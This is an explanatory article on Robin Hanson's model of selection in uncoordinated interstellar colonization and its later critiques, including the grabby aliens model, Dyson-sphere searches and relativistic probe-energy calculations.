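# Burning the Cosmic Commons: Robin Hanson's Model of Selection in Interstellar Colonization

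## Hanson's 1998 model of a colonization race

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) is a working paper by the economist Robin Hanson about how a civilization would spread from star to star if nobody coordinated the expansion. Hanson argued that after enough generations, the colonists at the outer boundary would all descend from those who had moved fastest, and would use nearly all their resources to move outward again. The "cosmic commons" are the unclaimed resources in space, which go to whoever reaches them first.

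Competition could determine how colonists behave at the frontier and still leave most of the universe's matter and energy untouched, although the paper's title may suggest that the race would destroy most usable resources. Hanson compares the race to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and mostly spares the slow-burning trunks.

### Guessing at alien motives

Hanson wrote for people who search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The universe is old and very large, yet no aliens seem to have come here. How surprising this is depends partly on what advanced societies want, which astronomers had mostly judged by intuition. Carl Sagan and William Newman, whom Hanson quotes, reasoned in 1983 that aggressive societies destroy themselves soon after they invent weapons capable of it, leaving peaceful ones to settle the galaxy. Michael Papagiannis expected a galaxy of "stable, highly ethical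 and spiritual civilizations." John Barrow and Frank Tipler held nearly the opposite view, that colonists would fill every niche and exhaust the material resources behind them.

These guesses also went into the mathematics. Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, borrowed equations from population biology that treat colonists much like a diffusing gas. The equations required an emigration rate, and they chose about one person in a hundred million per year. Their reference points included a fleet that a Chinese emperor lost in the third century BC, the European settlement of North America, and an imagined space city of 10,000 people leaving once a century. Their results depended little on the exact rate but heavily on the assumed population growth. With some growth, a civilization had to last about 30 million years for its frontier to reach Earth from the nearest likely origin.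 With zero growth, it had to last 13 billion years, about the age of the universe. Newman and Sagan wrote that nobody can reliably forecast the social behavior of an advanced civilization.

Hanson wanted to derive emigration and growth from the model instead of assuming them. The idea came from Carl Feynman, who had remarked that a selection effect might determine how colonists behave at a distant frontier. Hanson announced the paper by email on March 17, 1998, and the surviving draft dates from July of that year. The following March, Hanson (1999) reported in a message headed *Burning Cosmic Commons* that the planetary science journal *Icarus* had asked for a revision. No journal version followed, and a curriculum vitae with citation counts from April 2022 still lists the paper under "other," apart from Hanson's peer-reviewed and edited work. The central derivations are short enough, though,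 for readers to check by hand.

### What the model assumes

Space in the model is nearly empty except for scattered oases, which are places rich in resources, such as star systems. A seed is a craft that can land at an oasis, start a colony there and later launch more craft like itself. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a plain-language version of the argument, Hanson (2008) wrote that a seed could be any size from a grain of pollen to a battleship, and he did not expect it to carry a human crew.

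Selection requires that colonists differ in what they want and that their descendants resemble them. Colonies must also be independent enough to act on those differences. If one government could impose on every colony, for a million years, a standard personality that made colonists prefer to expand slowly, colonization would be slow and the model would not apply.

Selection also takes many generations, because a small advantage in speed matters little until it has compounded. The number of generations depends on technology. Hanson assumes that seeds fail more often the farther they fly, so the quickest way to travel a very long distance is to stop often and rebuild. *Space races*, a later paper on fast settlement, contrasts this with long-range colonization, in which probes cross great distances in few generations, so internal competition might lead to different strategies.

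The speed of light limits how fast the race can go and protects colonists at the front from those behind, since a threat or bribe sent after a fast-moving frontier arrives late, if at all. The assumption of fixed technology also protects them. If ships kept improving, a colony that started late could overtake one that started early, and a colony's position at the front would be weak evidence of its strategy. Hanson defends the assumption as a limiting case, for a time when colonists know the laws of physics well and have explored most possible designs. The race also cannot begin in earnest while the home system is still innovating quickly, because later expeditions would be richer and better equipped and could catch anyone who had already left.

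Finally, the model assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis before reaching it. The first seed to land gets the oasis, so faster seeds have an advantage. Hanson (1998) acknowledged in a reply to Wei Dai, a reader of the draft, that the assumption was also convenient. Selection alone is enough to predict behavior without property rights, but if colonists had such rights, their behavior would depend on what they valued, which Hanson did not know how to predict.

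The model is not a confident forecast, since in 2008 Hanson gave at least a 5 percent chance that it would, as a whole, apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants a million years from now.

### Why the frontier has no slack

Consider one colony. It lands, grows for s years, and then launches all its seeds at once toward oases at a distance x, at speed v. Let R(s) be the resources it has after that stay, less the fixed cost of building a launcher. Let C be the cost of one more seed, and let A be the number of seeds it must launch for one, on average, to survive the flight. Then the colony launches R(s)/C seeds, and the number that arrive is

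G = R(s) / (C × A)

Hanson calls G generational growth. A full generation, from landing to landing, takes T = s + x/v years, so the lineage advances at an average speed of x/T. (The time a seed needs to stop counts as part of s.)

The leading edge is the outermost part of the expanding wave, where nearly all oases are still free. A seed that survives the flight there will find somewhere to land, so G is the number of daughter colonies per colony. Suppose that colonists at the edge regularly double their number each generation (G = 2). Some of them could leave a little sooner, or aim a little farther, and still produce more than one successor each. Any who do so pull ahead of their neighbors while continuing to multiply. They soon become numerous in territory the others have yet to reach, so the colonists who still have G = 2 are behind the leading edge.

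This repeats until no choice of length of stay, distance, seed speed or seed design would let a lineage go faster without dying out. In Hanson's terms, a stable leading edge maximizes x/T subject to G being at least 1, and at the maximum G equals exactly 1. This means that on average one of a colony's seeds founds a new colony, however many it launches.

This selection effect does not mean that most colonists want to race. In *The Great Filter*, a companion essay on why the sky looks dead, Hanson (1998) wrote that others come to outnumber those who travel too slowly, linger too long or decline to reproduce. The essay cites work by the economists Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart on what they called Malthusian selection of preferences. The frontier is Malthusian in the sense that each colony only just replaces itself. Malthus's populations are limited by a shortage of land, but these colonists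 have free land ahead of them and use up their surplus on speed and on seeds that never arrive.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and are not Hanson's. Suppose that a colony's resources grow as a power of time, R = k s^a, and that seeds face the same danger in every light-year, so that A = e^(bx). Hold the speed and design of seeds fixed. Setting G = 1 then gives the distance that a colony can afford to aim for after a stay of s years:

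x = (a/b) × ln(s/s₀), where s₀ = (C/k)^(1/a)

Here s₀ is the time a colony needs to gather the resources for a single seed. Each light-year of flight takes the same time whatever the colony does, so maximizing the average speed means maximizing x/s, the distance traveled per year of waiting. That ratio peaks when ln(s/s₀) = 1. The best distance is therefore x = a/b, and the best stay is s = e × (C/k)^(1/a), with e ≈ 2.718.

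If a = 3, b = 0.03 per light-year, (C/k)^(1/a) = 10 years, and seeds fly at half the speed of light, colonists stay at an oasis for 27 years, then launch about 20 seeds toward oases 100 light-years away. On average, only one survives. The flight takes 200 years, and the frontier advances at 0.440 times the speed of light.

If some colonists hold back half their resources for other purposes, such as art, comfort or scholarship, they need 34 years to produce the same 20 seeds, and they advance at 0.427c. The seven-year delay is hardly noticeable in a generation of more than two centuries, but over 100,000 light-years, or a thousand generations, it adds up to about 7,000 years. These colonists arrive long after the racers have taken the best oases.

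Colonists who prefer large families also fall behind the frontier, even though they double in number every generation. Requiring two surviving seeds per colony halves the resources available for each survivor, which again limits their speed to 0.427c.

### Sturdy seeds and late departures

Under Hanson's general rule, as in the example, a colony should leave when another year of growth would extend its reach by no more than the average yearly gain so far. In the example, that average is 3.7 light-years per year of waiting.

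If the danger per light-year is constant and local percentage growth is steady or rising, waiting another year adds at least as much distance as the average year of waiting so far. Colonists at the leading edge therefore delay launching until local growth has begun to slow. Hanson applied this result to our own descendants, assuming that the earliest colonists would have to follow roughly the same strategy as later racers. Economic growth on Earth has tended to accelerate, so these colonists would not leave the solar system in earnest until that trend had reversed.

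Hardness, a seed's ability to survive the flight, is also extremely valuable in the model. If the danger per light-year is constant, halving it replaces A with its square root. A colony that had to launch 20 plain seeds to land one would need only four or five of the harder kind, so it would be worth spending about four and a half times as many resources on each. The benefit grows with the losses. If only one in a trillion plain seeds survives, halving the danger reduces the number needed to land one to a million, and halving it again reduces that to a thousand. Any other invention that halves the danger everywhere is worth just as much, so this kind of race would reward very large spending on shielding, repair and anything else that keeps a seed intact.

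Constant danger is a reference case and should not be taken too literally. Hanson notes that if it held exactly, and colonists cared only about averages, a seed facing competition for landing sites would always do better by landing farther out, so none would ever land.

### Life behind the leading edge

Small random variations in launch time and flight speed also leave some colonies behind the front, where other colonists already hold many of the oases. Hanson gave these stragglers more attention than the leaders because most of the colonized volume will eventually be far behind the front.

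For a straggler, the value of landing at a given place and time is the number of seeds it can later deliver, times the chance that each finds a free oasis, times the value of landing there. Each colony chooses how long to stay, how far to send its seeds and what type to send so as to maximize this product. Choices along the whole chain of colonies therefore depend on where descendants will be relative to the front, and a delay reduces the value of landing more the nearer a colony is to the front.

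Later generations stay longer at each oasis because delay does less harm farther back in the wave. A colony waits while its resources grow faster than delay reduces the value of its seeds, so colonies farther back tolerate slower growth before they launch. Where the wave has settled into a steady shape, each generation on average falls further behind, grows in number and sends more seeds to the next site. If seed hardness is fixed, those seeds also fly more slowly. As free oases become scarce, colonists try landing at poorer kinds of oasis and devote more resources to finding out which sites are open.

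Because each oasis has finite resources and flight always carries some minimum danger, colonists refuse to settle where growth falls below a certain rate, so some oases are never colonized. Hanson used this to argue that an untouched solar system like ours could lie in a region that a wave had already crossed, a prediction astronomers could test. In the 1999 message, he said that a wave uses up whatever lets a seed grow quickly into a launching site and leaves what doesn't help colonists get back to the front. If comets were more useful for this than asteroids, a wave might leave plenty of asteroids and few comets.

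### The limits that Hanson listed

The colonists in the model are risk-neutral, meaning they care about the average number of successors and not the spread. Hanson thought this reasonable for accidents that strike seeds separately, because a strategy with copies across a wide frontier can survive many local failures. The assumption is more doubtful for disasters that hit a whole region at once, such as a gamma-ray burst or a collision with another civilization's wave, neither of which the model includes. The model also treats the space between oases as uniform, though in real galaxies it varies. It gives little detail on the first departures from home, when technology is still changing and a single failure could matter a great deal.

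A larger gap is coordination among colonies, which Hanson left for future work in the 1998 paper, along with property rights. Ten years later he suggested that intense competition might itself produce local cooperation. Related colonies might follow one another outward, keep out predators and avoid aiming at the same oasis, though each group would still be racing the others.

The paper assumes that colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences and go on chasing the front, though Hanson notes that a better model would have to include drift in those preferences. When a correspondent objected in March 1998 that mutation would turn some pioneers into squatters, Hanson replied a few days later that this sounded plausible and that the model did not cover it. In the 2008 chapter, Hanson expected a few stay-put colonists to give up the race and develop the place where they were, and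 thought that even a small number could fill an emptied region with life. Selection against leaving such colonists behind is weak, since with the illustrative figures used earlier, a lineage that sets aside 1 percent of its resources at every stop arrives only about 90 years late after 100,000 light-years.

Hanson called the omission of slower waves perhaps the most serious limit of the model. The first colonists take what supports the fastest growth, and others with different preferences could follow and live on what remains. A second wave that starts from the same origin and moves at 79 percent of the first wave's speed has filled about half the first wave's volume at any given moment, since volume goes as the cube of distance and 0.79 cubed is roughly one half. Hanson thought it reasonable to ignore only waves substantially slower than that. The programmer Hal Finney pressed the objection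 in 1999, pointing out that the stars and the big planets would still be there for anyone adapted to use them. Hanson agreed and added that third and fourth waves might follow until life that stays had filled everything in, though this could take longer than a simple analysis would suggest.

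## Evidence from living populations and from astronomy

Hanson thought the model might also apply to other kinds of colonization, including the spread of living things into new territory. Biologists can repeat that process many times in a laboratory and compare the results.

Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, let bean beetles spread through rows of connected dishes for ten generations. In nine invasions, the beetles bred where they arrived. In nine others, the experimenters randomly shuffled the beetles among the dishes after each round of movement, which kept fast movers from collecting at the front. The unshuffled populations spread 8.9 percent farther on average, and their descendants dispersed farther in later tests. Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (2017), in *Rapid trait evolution drives increased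 speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, ran a similar experiment with flour beetles in 60 landscapes over eight generations and found a 6 percent gain in speed.

So a frontier can select for fast movers within a few generations. But chance matters where founders are few. The two slowest bean-beetle invasions were both unshuffled, and flour beetles from the edge multiplied about 10 percent more slowly than shuffled ones, possibly because harmful genes had spread by accident. Colonists who plan their routes and correct copying errors might avoid such accidents, but the beetle experiments didn't test this. The experiments also ran for too few generations to show whether selection pushes speed all the way to the limit Hanson derived. Life at the front also doesn't have to be greedy. Fronhofer and Altermatt (2015), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks during experimental range expansions*,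 found more dispersal at the margins of their laboratory landscapes, along with signs of more "prudent" foraging.

### What a passing wave would leave behind

The 1998 paper also applied the model to astronomical evidence. Hanson was not very surprised that aliens are missing from Earth, since even a crowded galaxy could contain a few overlooked systems, or that radio searches had failed, since they had covered only a small part of the range of possible alien signals. He found it more puzzling that so much matter and starlight seemed to be going unused. The astronomers Jugaku and Nishimura had surveyed 230 nearby sunlike stars and found that the matter around each star intercepted less than one percent of its light, assuming that matter reradiated the energy near 300 kelvins, about room temperature.

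In Hanson's wildfire comparison, colonists waste resources because they are in a hurry. Collecting most of a star's light, or mining the star itself, may take too long to give an acceptable return to colonists trying to keep up with the frontier. An untouched system like ours would then be in a large quiet region, where the few stragglers would have no obvious reason to signal us.

This account fits what astronomers had seen in 1998, but it also makes predictions that they had not tested:

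- There should be a "wall" of fresh colonization somewhere, perhaps very far away. Given how fast colonies grow and how often seeds fail, the model even predicts the wall's thickness and speed. How bright it would look depends on how much radiation new colonies give off.
- Resources that support rapid growth should be scarcer near us than ordinary astrophysics predicts. If researchers ranked local resources by the fastest growth each could support, the ranking should stop abruptly at some rate.
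- There should be debris, such as abandoned mines and launchers, failed seeds and perhaps exhaust. The colonists have no particular reason to hide it, though good recyclers would leave less.

These predictions matter because quiet surroundings alone are weak evidence for a past wave. Hanson acknowledged that the sky is not puzzling if almost no star system ever produces interstellar colonists. A local shortage of fast-growth resources would be stronger evidence, but astronomers could recognize it only if they knew how fast the best possible technology would allow growth on each kind of material.

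### Searches for intercepted starlight

Astronomers have since surveyed far more stars than the original 230. They mostly look for Dyson spheres, hypothetical swarms of energy collectors around a star, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A swarm would give off the energy it absorbed as waste heat, making the star look unusually bright in the infrared.

The largest of these searches, Project Hephaistos, examined about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years. In 2024 it reported seven candidates, all small red stars, whose infrared light would fit swarms that intercept 7 to 17 percent of the starlight. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, pointed the James Webb Space Telescope at two of them and found a distant galaxy almost directly behind each star, about one arcsecond away. The earlier infrared telescope, which blurs together objects several arcseconds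 apart, had added the galaxy's light to the star's.

The other five candidates have no confirmed explanation. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the candidate stars look like ordinary mature red dwarfs, which makes the dust around young stars a poor explanation. Background galaxies are a better one because, as Zackrisson and colleagues note, the infrared light of most of the seven is slightly off center from the star, and several have radio sources close by. If all seven are false alarms, at most about one star in 1.5 million has a swarm that this search could detect, at 95 percent confidence, according to *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026).

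Other searches target whole galaxies. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, set limits for 19,617 galaxies. They generously assumed that all of a galaxy's mid-infrared light might be waste heat. Even so, they found with 95 percent confidence that at most about one nearby galaxy in 6,200 turns at least 21 percent of a Milky Way's worth of starlight into heat near 300 kelvins. Their filters that exclude unusually active galaxies would also remove a galaxy full of collectors, but the limits hardly changed without the filters.

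These results make it much less likely that large collectors are common. They do little to test the 1998 model, which predicts few such projects behind the frontier, because the empty results are consistent with both the model and a universe with no colonists. The searches are stronger evidence against the idea that slower waves later fill a region and use its starlight, at least if such waves have already passed through our part of the universe.

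### Why the quiet region might not stay quiet

In the 2008 chapter, selection barely acts against colonists who stay put, which weakens the prediction of quiet regions. Hanson wrote that if some colonists stayed at every oasis, all the oases would soon be well developed. If colonists stayed at only a few, they would eventually send seeds to the abandoned oases nearby, and filling the region would take only a little longer. Either way, the land behind the frontier would change "from dead and empty to lively and full."

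Later arrivals would find these colonists hard to dislodge. Hanson assumes a defense-dominant setting, in which holding territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it. Travel between stars takes so many resources that invading even a moderately developed oasis would use more than it could gain. Attacking with long-range weapons might take little effort, but it would probably destroy an oasis without capturing its resources. A region's population would therefore depend for a long time on which of the first colonists had left people behind and how soon those people began to spread.

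Those choices are hard to predict. Because the settlers exist in spite of selection at the frontier, Hanson regards their strategies as somewhat arbitrary. Other kinds of selection might eventually act on them, but he does not work these out in the chapter. He therefore gives no forecast for most of the colonized volume, since even his cautious 5 percent estimate concerns only life toward the edge of the wave.

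The change also affects how to interpret the untouched look of nearby stars. If a wave leaves thriving colonies behind it, that look suggests that no wave has come through. Hanson offered another possible explanation, that powerful weapons might force the inhabitants to hide. But in the 1998 paper he had seen no obvious reason for colonists to conceal themselves, and a hidden population is much harder to test for than an absent one.

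### The grabby aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) assumes that advanced expansion is easy to see. It calls a civilization "grabby" if it expands fast, keeps expanding and visibly changes the space it holds. In the model, grabby civilizations begin at random places, spread in all directions at the same speed, and stop only where they meet one another. The model has three parameters: how often these civilizations begin, how fast they spread, and how steeply the chance of a new one rises with time.

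The last of these comes from a model that Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. In the model, life must pass through n hard steps to reach an advanced stage, and each step is so improbable that it would usually take much longer than the planet lasts. The chance of completing all of them within a time T is then proportional to Tⁿ. On the rare planets where life succeeds, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of the available time.

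Researchers can estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history. Earth can support complex life for about 1.1 billion more years, out of a total of about 5.4 billion. If that remainder is a typical gap between steps, there have been about four. Using the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear as the typical gap would suggest about twelve. Hanson and colleagues use a power of 6 as their middle value and consider 3 to 12 plausible.

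A power this high makes humanity look early. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce advanced life. About 95 percent of stars outlast the sun, some by a factor of roughly 2,000, so most advanced life should appear in the distant future. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, the present falls within about the first 11 percent of arrival dates. If some stay habitable for more than a trillion years, it falls within the first 1 percent.

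The proposed explanation is that grabby civilizations will eventually fill the universe, which sets a deadline for others to arise in empty space. Anyone who sees an apparently empty universe must therefore have arrived before that deadline.

Hanson and colleagues treat humanity's date as typical of when such civilizations begin, and use it to estimate how often they do. This does not require humans to become grabby. They compare it to judging a planet's gravity from how high one could jump, even if one never jumps.

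The speed estimate is based on the fact that we see no grabby civilizations in the sky. If they spread slowly, many of them should look huge from Earth. At close to the speed of light, they would arrive soon after their light does, so few observers would see them coming. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit the empty sky poorly, and the paper concludes that the true speed is probably more than half the speed of light.

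With these inputs, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume. Each will eventually hold somewhere between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

#### How it differs from the 1998 model

In the 1998 model, a colonization wave could have passed the solar system and left it looking untouched. In the 2021 model, space looks different once a grabby civilization has taken it, so humanity can tell that it is outside such space. The sky looks empty in this model because the aliens are far away and spreading fast. The change could also be subtler, and astronomers may have overlooked it. In that case they might find long circular borders in the sky, but the lack of visible aliens would no longer be evidence of how fast they spread.

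Internal selection plays a smaller role here than it did in 1998. It gives a reason to expect that some civilizations keep expanding. Hanson and colleagues point out that on Earth, species, cultures and organizations have tended to move into unoccupied territory, and that repeated expansion often favors whatever behavior promotes it, regardless of individual motives. Competition to expand faster could also make the speed of expansion steady over large distances.

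However, the 2021 paper infers that speed from astronomical observations, not from the choices of individual colonies. A civilization under one firm government that expanded at the same speed with plenty of resources to spare would fit the data equally well. Even strong evidence for grabby aliens would therefore not show that frontier colonists use everything they have to move outward.

#### Is humanity really early?

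The puzzle of why humanity appeared so early depends heavily on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. These planets may suffer strong flares, lose their atmospheres early, or keep one side permanently facing the star. If almost none of them can support advanced life, humanity may not be especially early, and the model loses much of its appeal.

Hanson and colleagues reply that nearly all of these planets would have to be ruled out to remove the puzzle, since being somewhat worse than Earth is not enough. They add that the supposed handicaps matter most to life that follows Earth's path, and that ocean worlds, a large fraction of all planets, would avoid most of these handicaps. This is a fair answer, but it assumes that many different paths lead to advanced life, and Earth provides only one example.

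The speed estimate also depends on how we reason from our own existence. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, adopt the Self-Indication Assumption, which favors theories that contain more observers in our position. Slow expansion leaves more empty space for civilizations like ours, so given the paper's other assumptions, self-indication multiplies the probability of each expansion speed v by 1/v³. Someone who initially thought 10 percent and 90 percent of the speed of light equally likely would then favor the slower speed by 729 to 1.

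An empty sky can cancel this penalty. Let α measure how often expanding civilizations appear, let v be a fraction of the speed of light, and let K be a constant that depends on the history of planet formation. In Olson and Ord's equations, the two relevant chances are

P(no one has reached us) = e^(−αKv³)

P(no one is visible) = e^(−αK(1 − v³))

Their product is e^(−αK), which does not contain v. If astronomers were certain that no expanding civilization is visible, beliefs about speed would go back to what they were originally. Fast expansion would again be plausible, but for someone who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption, the empty sky would not be evidence for it.

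### Would foresight prevent the race?

In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) doubts that advanced civilizations would expand this way. The paper contrasts an "empire-state," which keeps colonizing, with a "city-state," which stays compact and tries to use its resources as efficiently as possible. Ćirković argues that once a civilization is no longer biological, it no longer has the old reasons to fill every niche or leave many descendants. Colonization also takes a lot of resources, and a civilization that stays home can draw energy from a star's remnant for a very long time.

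Ćirković calls Hanson's scenario almost a *reductio ad absurdum* of expansionism. Humans have recognized the danger while still living on one planet, so older and wiser civilizations would presumably see it too. Since delay would be harmful, they would probably commit early to a different course.

This may well be right about what most civilizations want, but the selection argument does not depend on the majority. Hanson and colleagues allow that perhaps only a tiny fraction ever begin sustained, rapid expansion, and argue that these few could still have a vastly disproportionate effect. Their model assumes that the ratio of quiet to grabby civilizations does not affect where grabby ones begin or how fast they spread. So even if Ćirković were right about all but one civilization in ten million, the exceptions would still control the same share of the universe.

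Foresight would also have to work inside each civilization, because a majority that saw the danger and stayed home would not stop a minority from leaving. Sagan and Newman recognized a similar requirement in their argument for peaceful colonists, writing that restraint must apply "with very high precision, to every state and every individual." Knowing how the race would end is not enough to prevent it, but foresight could do so if it led to lasting control over who may leave.

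Moving beyond biology would not remove selection either, because selection does not require genes or sexual reproduction. Ćirković notes that digital minds could copy themselves with few resources. If the copies inherit their originals' goals, and some goals lead to faster spread than others, the frontier will still fill with the minds that spread faster.

A more direct answer to the problem of exceptions is containment, an idea Ćirković takes from an earlier author, Parkinson. Efficient city-states might restrain any neighbor that tried to build an empire. This could work if the city-states were already spread widely enough to block the empire's expansion, but they would find it much harder to catch a frontier that had already left at a large fraction of the speed of light.

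Ćirković also cites the absence of any visible galaxy-wide civilization, and the 2026 limits strengthen that point. Civilizations may be common but almost never expand, or they may be rare and far away. Hanson and colleagues estimate how rare expansion would have to be under the first explanation. With their middle value for the number of hard steps, we should expect even one other civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for every grabby one. To expect one that is active now, the ratio would have to exceed ten million, assuming that each lasts a million years.

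## Calculations of how much a race would burn

Hanson's model predicts how colonists at the frontier would behave in a race, but neither the 1998 paper nor the 2008 chapter estimates how much of the universe they would use up. In the chapter, Hanson assumes that each oasis has a limited stock of resources that colonists can use quickly, and that they can't soon reuse what they spend on seeds for other purposes. The stock that they can't use quickly may be far larger.

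A star like the sun turns less than a tenth of one percent of its mass into light over ten billion years. If colonists captured all of that light for 100,000 years, about the time light takes to cross our galaxy, they would use less than a hundred-millionth of the energy in the star's mass. So frontier colonists could use everything they collect, as the model predicts, and still leave almost all of the galaxy's energy unused. The loss would be much larger if they could convert the mass itself into energy.

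### What is at stake

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the value lost while the universe's resources go unused "astronomical waste". His 2003 paper on the subject cites an estimate that about 10⁴⁶ potential human lives are lost for every century that colonization of our galactic supercluster is delayed. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should still care more about safety than speed, because delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what is available, while a catastrophe that prevented colonization would waste all of it.

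Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated how many galaxies probes from Earth could reach before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. Probes could reach about 120 million galaxies at 50 percent of the speed of light, 760 million at 80 percent, and 4.1 billion at 99 percent. Waiting a million years to launch would hardly change these figures, because the expansion puts only about one more galaxy out of reach each year.

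By these figures, a race that burned 1 percent of 4.1 billion galaxies would lose roughly as much as a delay of 40 million years. If it burned a millionth, it would lose as much as a delay of about 4,000 years. The loss from a race could therefore be disastrous or minor, depending on the fraction burned.

### What extra speed costs

As a craft approaches the speed of light, its kinetic energy grows without limit, but its travel time hardly falls. The following figures come from the formulas of special relativity.

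| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Kinetic energy (multiple of the energy in the craft's own mass) | Years to travel 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 200,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 125,000 |
| 0.99 | 6.1 | 101,010 |
| 0.999 | 21 | 100,100 |
| 0.9999 | 70 | 100,010 |

Going from 0.99c to 0.999c takes about 3.5 times the kinetic energy and saves 0.9 percent of the travel time. The next step, to 0.9999c, more than triples the energy again and saves only 0.09 percent.

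A small gain in speed can still matter to racers, because they care about who arrives first. A lead of 0.9 percent over 100,000 light-years is about 900 years, which is plenty of time to claim a star. Extra speed also matters more at the greatest distances, since the expansion of space slows a coasting probe. The volume within reach at the speed of light is about one and a half times the volume within reach at 0.99c. A racer might well burn resources for the extra speed, so the next question is how much of the universe that would use up.

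In *Space races*, Sandberg tried to answer this for a civilization that can turn mass entirely into energy. Suppose that it makes a fraction f of its available mass into probes and burns the rest to launch them. Their top speed is then

v = c × √(1 − f²)

If half the mass goes into probes, they can fly at 0.87c. If a tenth does, they can fly at 0.995c, but there are only a fifth as many.

Stopping also takes fuel. Even with a perfect rocket that turns mass into light, a probe flying at 0.87c must start with at least 3.7 times the mass of its payload, and one flying at 0.995c needs about 20 times. By the same calculation, a less efficient fusion rocket needs about 64,000 times the payload at 0.87c. The most distant probes may not need to brake, because the expansion of space slows them.

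Dust also limits a probe's speed. Sandberg assumes that a probe cannot survive an impact with more energy than it takes to break all the bonds holding the probe together. A grain of 2.5 micrograms would destroy even a one-kilogram probe as strong as diamond at about 0.63c. Heavier probes could fly faster, at 0.97c for ten kilograms and more than 0.999c for a hundred, though it is unclear how common such large grains are. Interstellar gas is also a hazard because it hits a fast probe like a beam of protons. It would heat a one-meter cube to the melting point of iron at about 0.997c, but a long, thin probe could go faster.

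Even so, the total is small. By Sandberg's figures, the mass of one solar system could send at least 5,000 tonnes of probes to every star in the reachable universe at 0.96c. Sandberg also considers a speed so high that even the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang becomes a hazard. One solar system can supply the energy to launch at 0.87c, and reaching the higher speed would take about 100 million times as much, so it would use at most about 100 million solar systems. Since there are about 10²² stars within reach, that is at most about one part in 100 trillion of the total available.

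These calculations assume nearly ideal engines, and a civilization with worse ones would burn more. But the calculated amounts are so far below what is available that the pursuit of speed alone is unlikely to consume most of the universe. Sandberg reaches the same conclusion but warns that very large numbers of probes could use up any amount of resources.

### When one side is richer

Sandberg also considers two groups that start from the same place at the same time. If each can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources can take everything by sending probes of the same mass to the same destinations and using its surplus to make them faster. The poorer group could concentrate on a few targets, but the richer one could see this and do the same.

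Secrecy and timing complicate this result. In one of Sandberg's examples, the first group has 80 percent of a solar system's resources and launches at once toward a destination 200 light-years away, which it reaches in 240 years at 0.83c. The second group can manage only 0.55c, which would take 361 years. But if it first settles nearby systems and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive in 214 years. To win, it must gather resources for at least 7 years but no more than 40, because a longer delay gives the first group too much of a head start.

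The first group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby systems itself. Settling them first is worthwhile even without a rival, and the benefit grows with the distance to be travelled. Over a billion light-years, a speed gain of one part in a billion is worth waiting a year for. Using a lot of resources early can therefore increase what a civilization eventually holds, and only the resources used to cancel a rival's effort are clearly wasted.

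Once both sides reach the maximum safe speed, however, neither can get ahead by spending more on speed. They may then gamble on risky probes, or send more of them in the hope that one gets through first. Sandberg compares these extra probes to lottery tickets.

### Fewer stops, less selection

In the earlier example, colonists who hold back half their resources lose the race gradually, over a thousand hops. If probes could cross the galaxy in one or two hops, there would be only one or two chances to fall behind. Selection would then have little effect, and the frontier would mostly reflect the values of whoever launched the first probes.

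Hanson rules this out in the 2008 chapter by assuming that no seed can reliably and rapidly travel a million light-years in a single voyage. Whether this is right depends on the danger per light-year, which nobody knows well. Sandberg finds that danger sets a nearly sharp limit on distance, because the number of probes needed to get one through is small up to some distance and rises exponentially beyond it.

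Because the universe is expanding, slower probes can reach farther if they stop occasionally to regain their speed. A probe launched at half the speed of light can reach 86 percent farther if it stops every billion years. Stopping as often as possible would raise the gain only to 90 percent.

A craft that could gather matter on the way, for fuel and for building copies of itself without stopping, would behave differently. The fastest such craft would have first access to everything ahead, and might ruin much of it by throwing it backward as exhaust. But matter at rest is hard to use at these speeds, because the craft must first accelerate it. Detours also lose time, since swerving by about 8 degrees from the direct line cancels the time saved by going from 0.99c to 0.999c.

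Competition between galaxies may leave more room for selection. Wei Dai, who had discussed Hanson's draft by email in 1998, suggests in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* that direct flights might become uncompetitive beyond some distance, such as ten times the usual gap between neighboring galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg's counts imply about one galaxy per cube of space 13 million light-years on a side. With hops ten times that long, colonists would take about 100 generations to reach the edge of the territory reachable at 0.99c. This is far fewer than the thousand generations within one galaxy, but it might be enough for a noticeable advantage to build up.

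### Racing now and consuming later

A 2012 thought experiment is about how much selection would matter if some racers were patient. One civilization, the Eudaimonians, wants to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives. Its rivals, the Locusts, want only to expand as fast as possible (now called "locust values"). Both set out at about the same time from nearby places.

The Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts' strategy and put off building anything enjoyable until they reach the most distant galaxies. Their probes only need to carry extra instructions for what to do afterward. A self-copying probe already needs a lot of technical and astronomical information, so these instructions might increase its data by only one part in a billion. Since data makes up a small part of a probe's mass, the instructions might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years,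 the Eudaimonians would fall about four light-days behind, which is less than they might gain or lose through luck.

Any penalty would be fatal in an endless race. But the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond the nearest several billion light-years out of reach, so the race ends before such a small handicap can matter. Copying errors are also less of a threat than in living things, because probes can compare several copies of their instructions and correct any differences.

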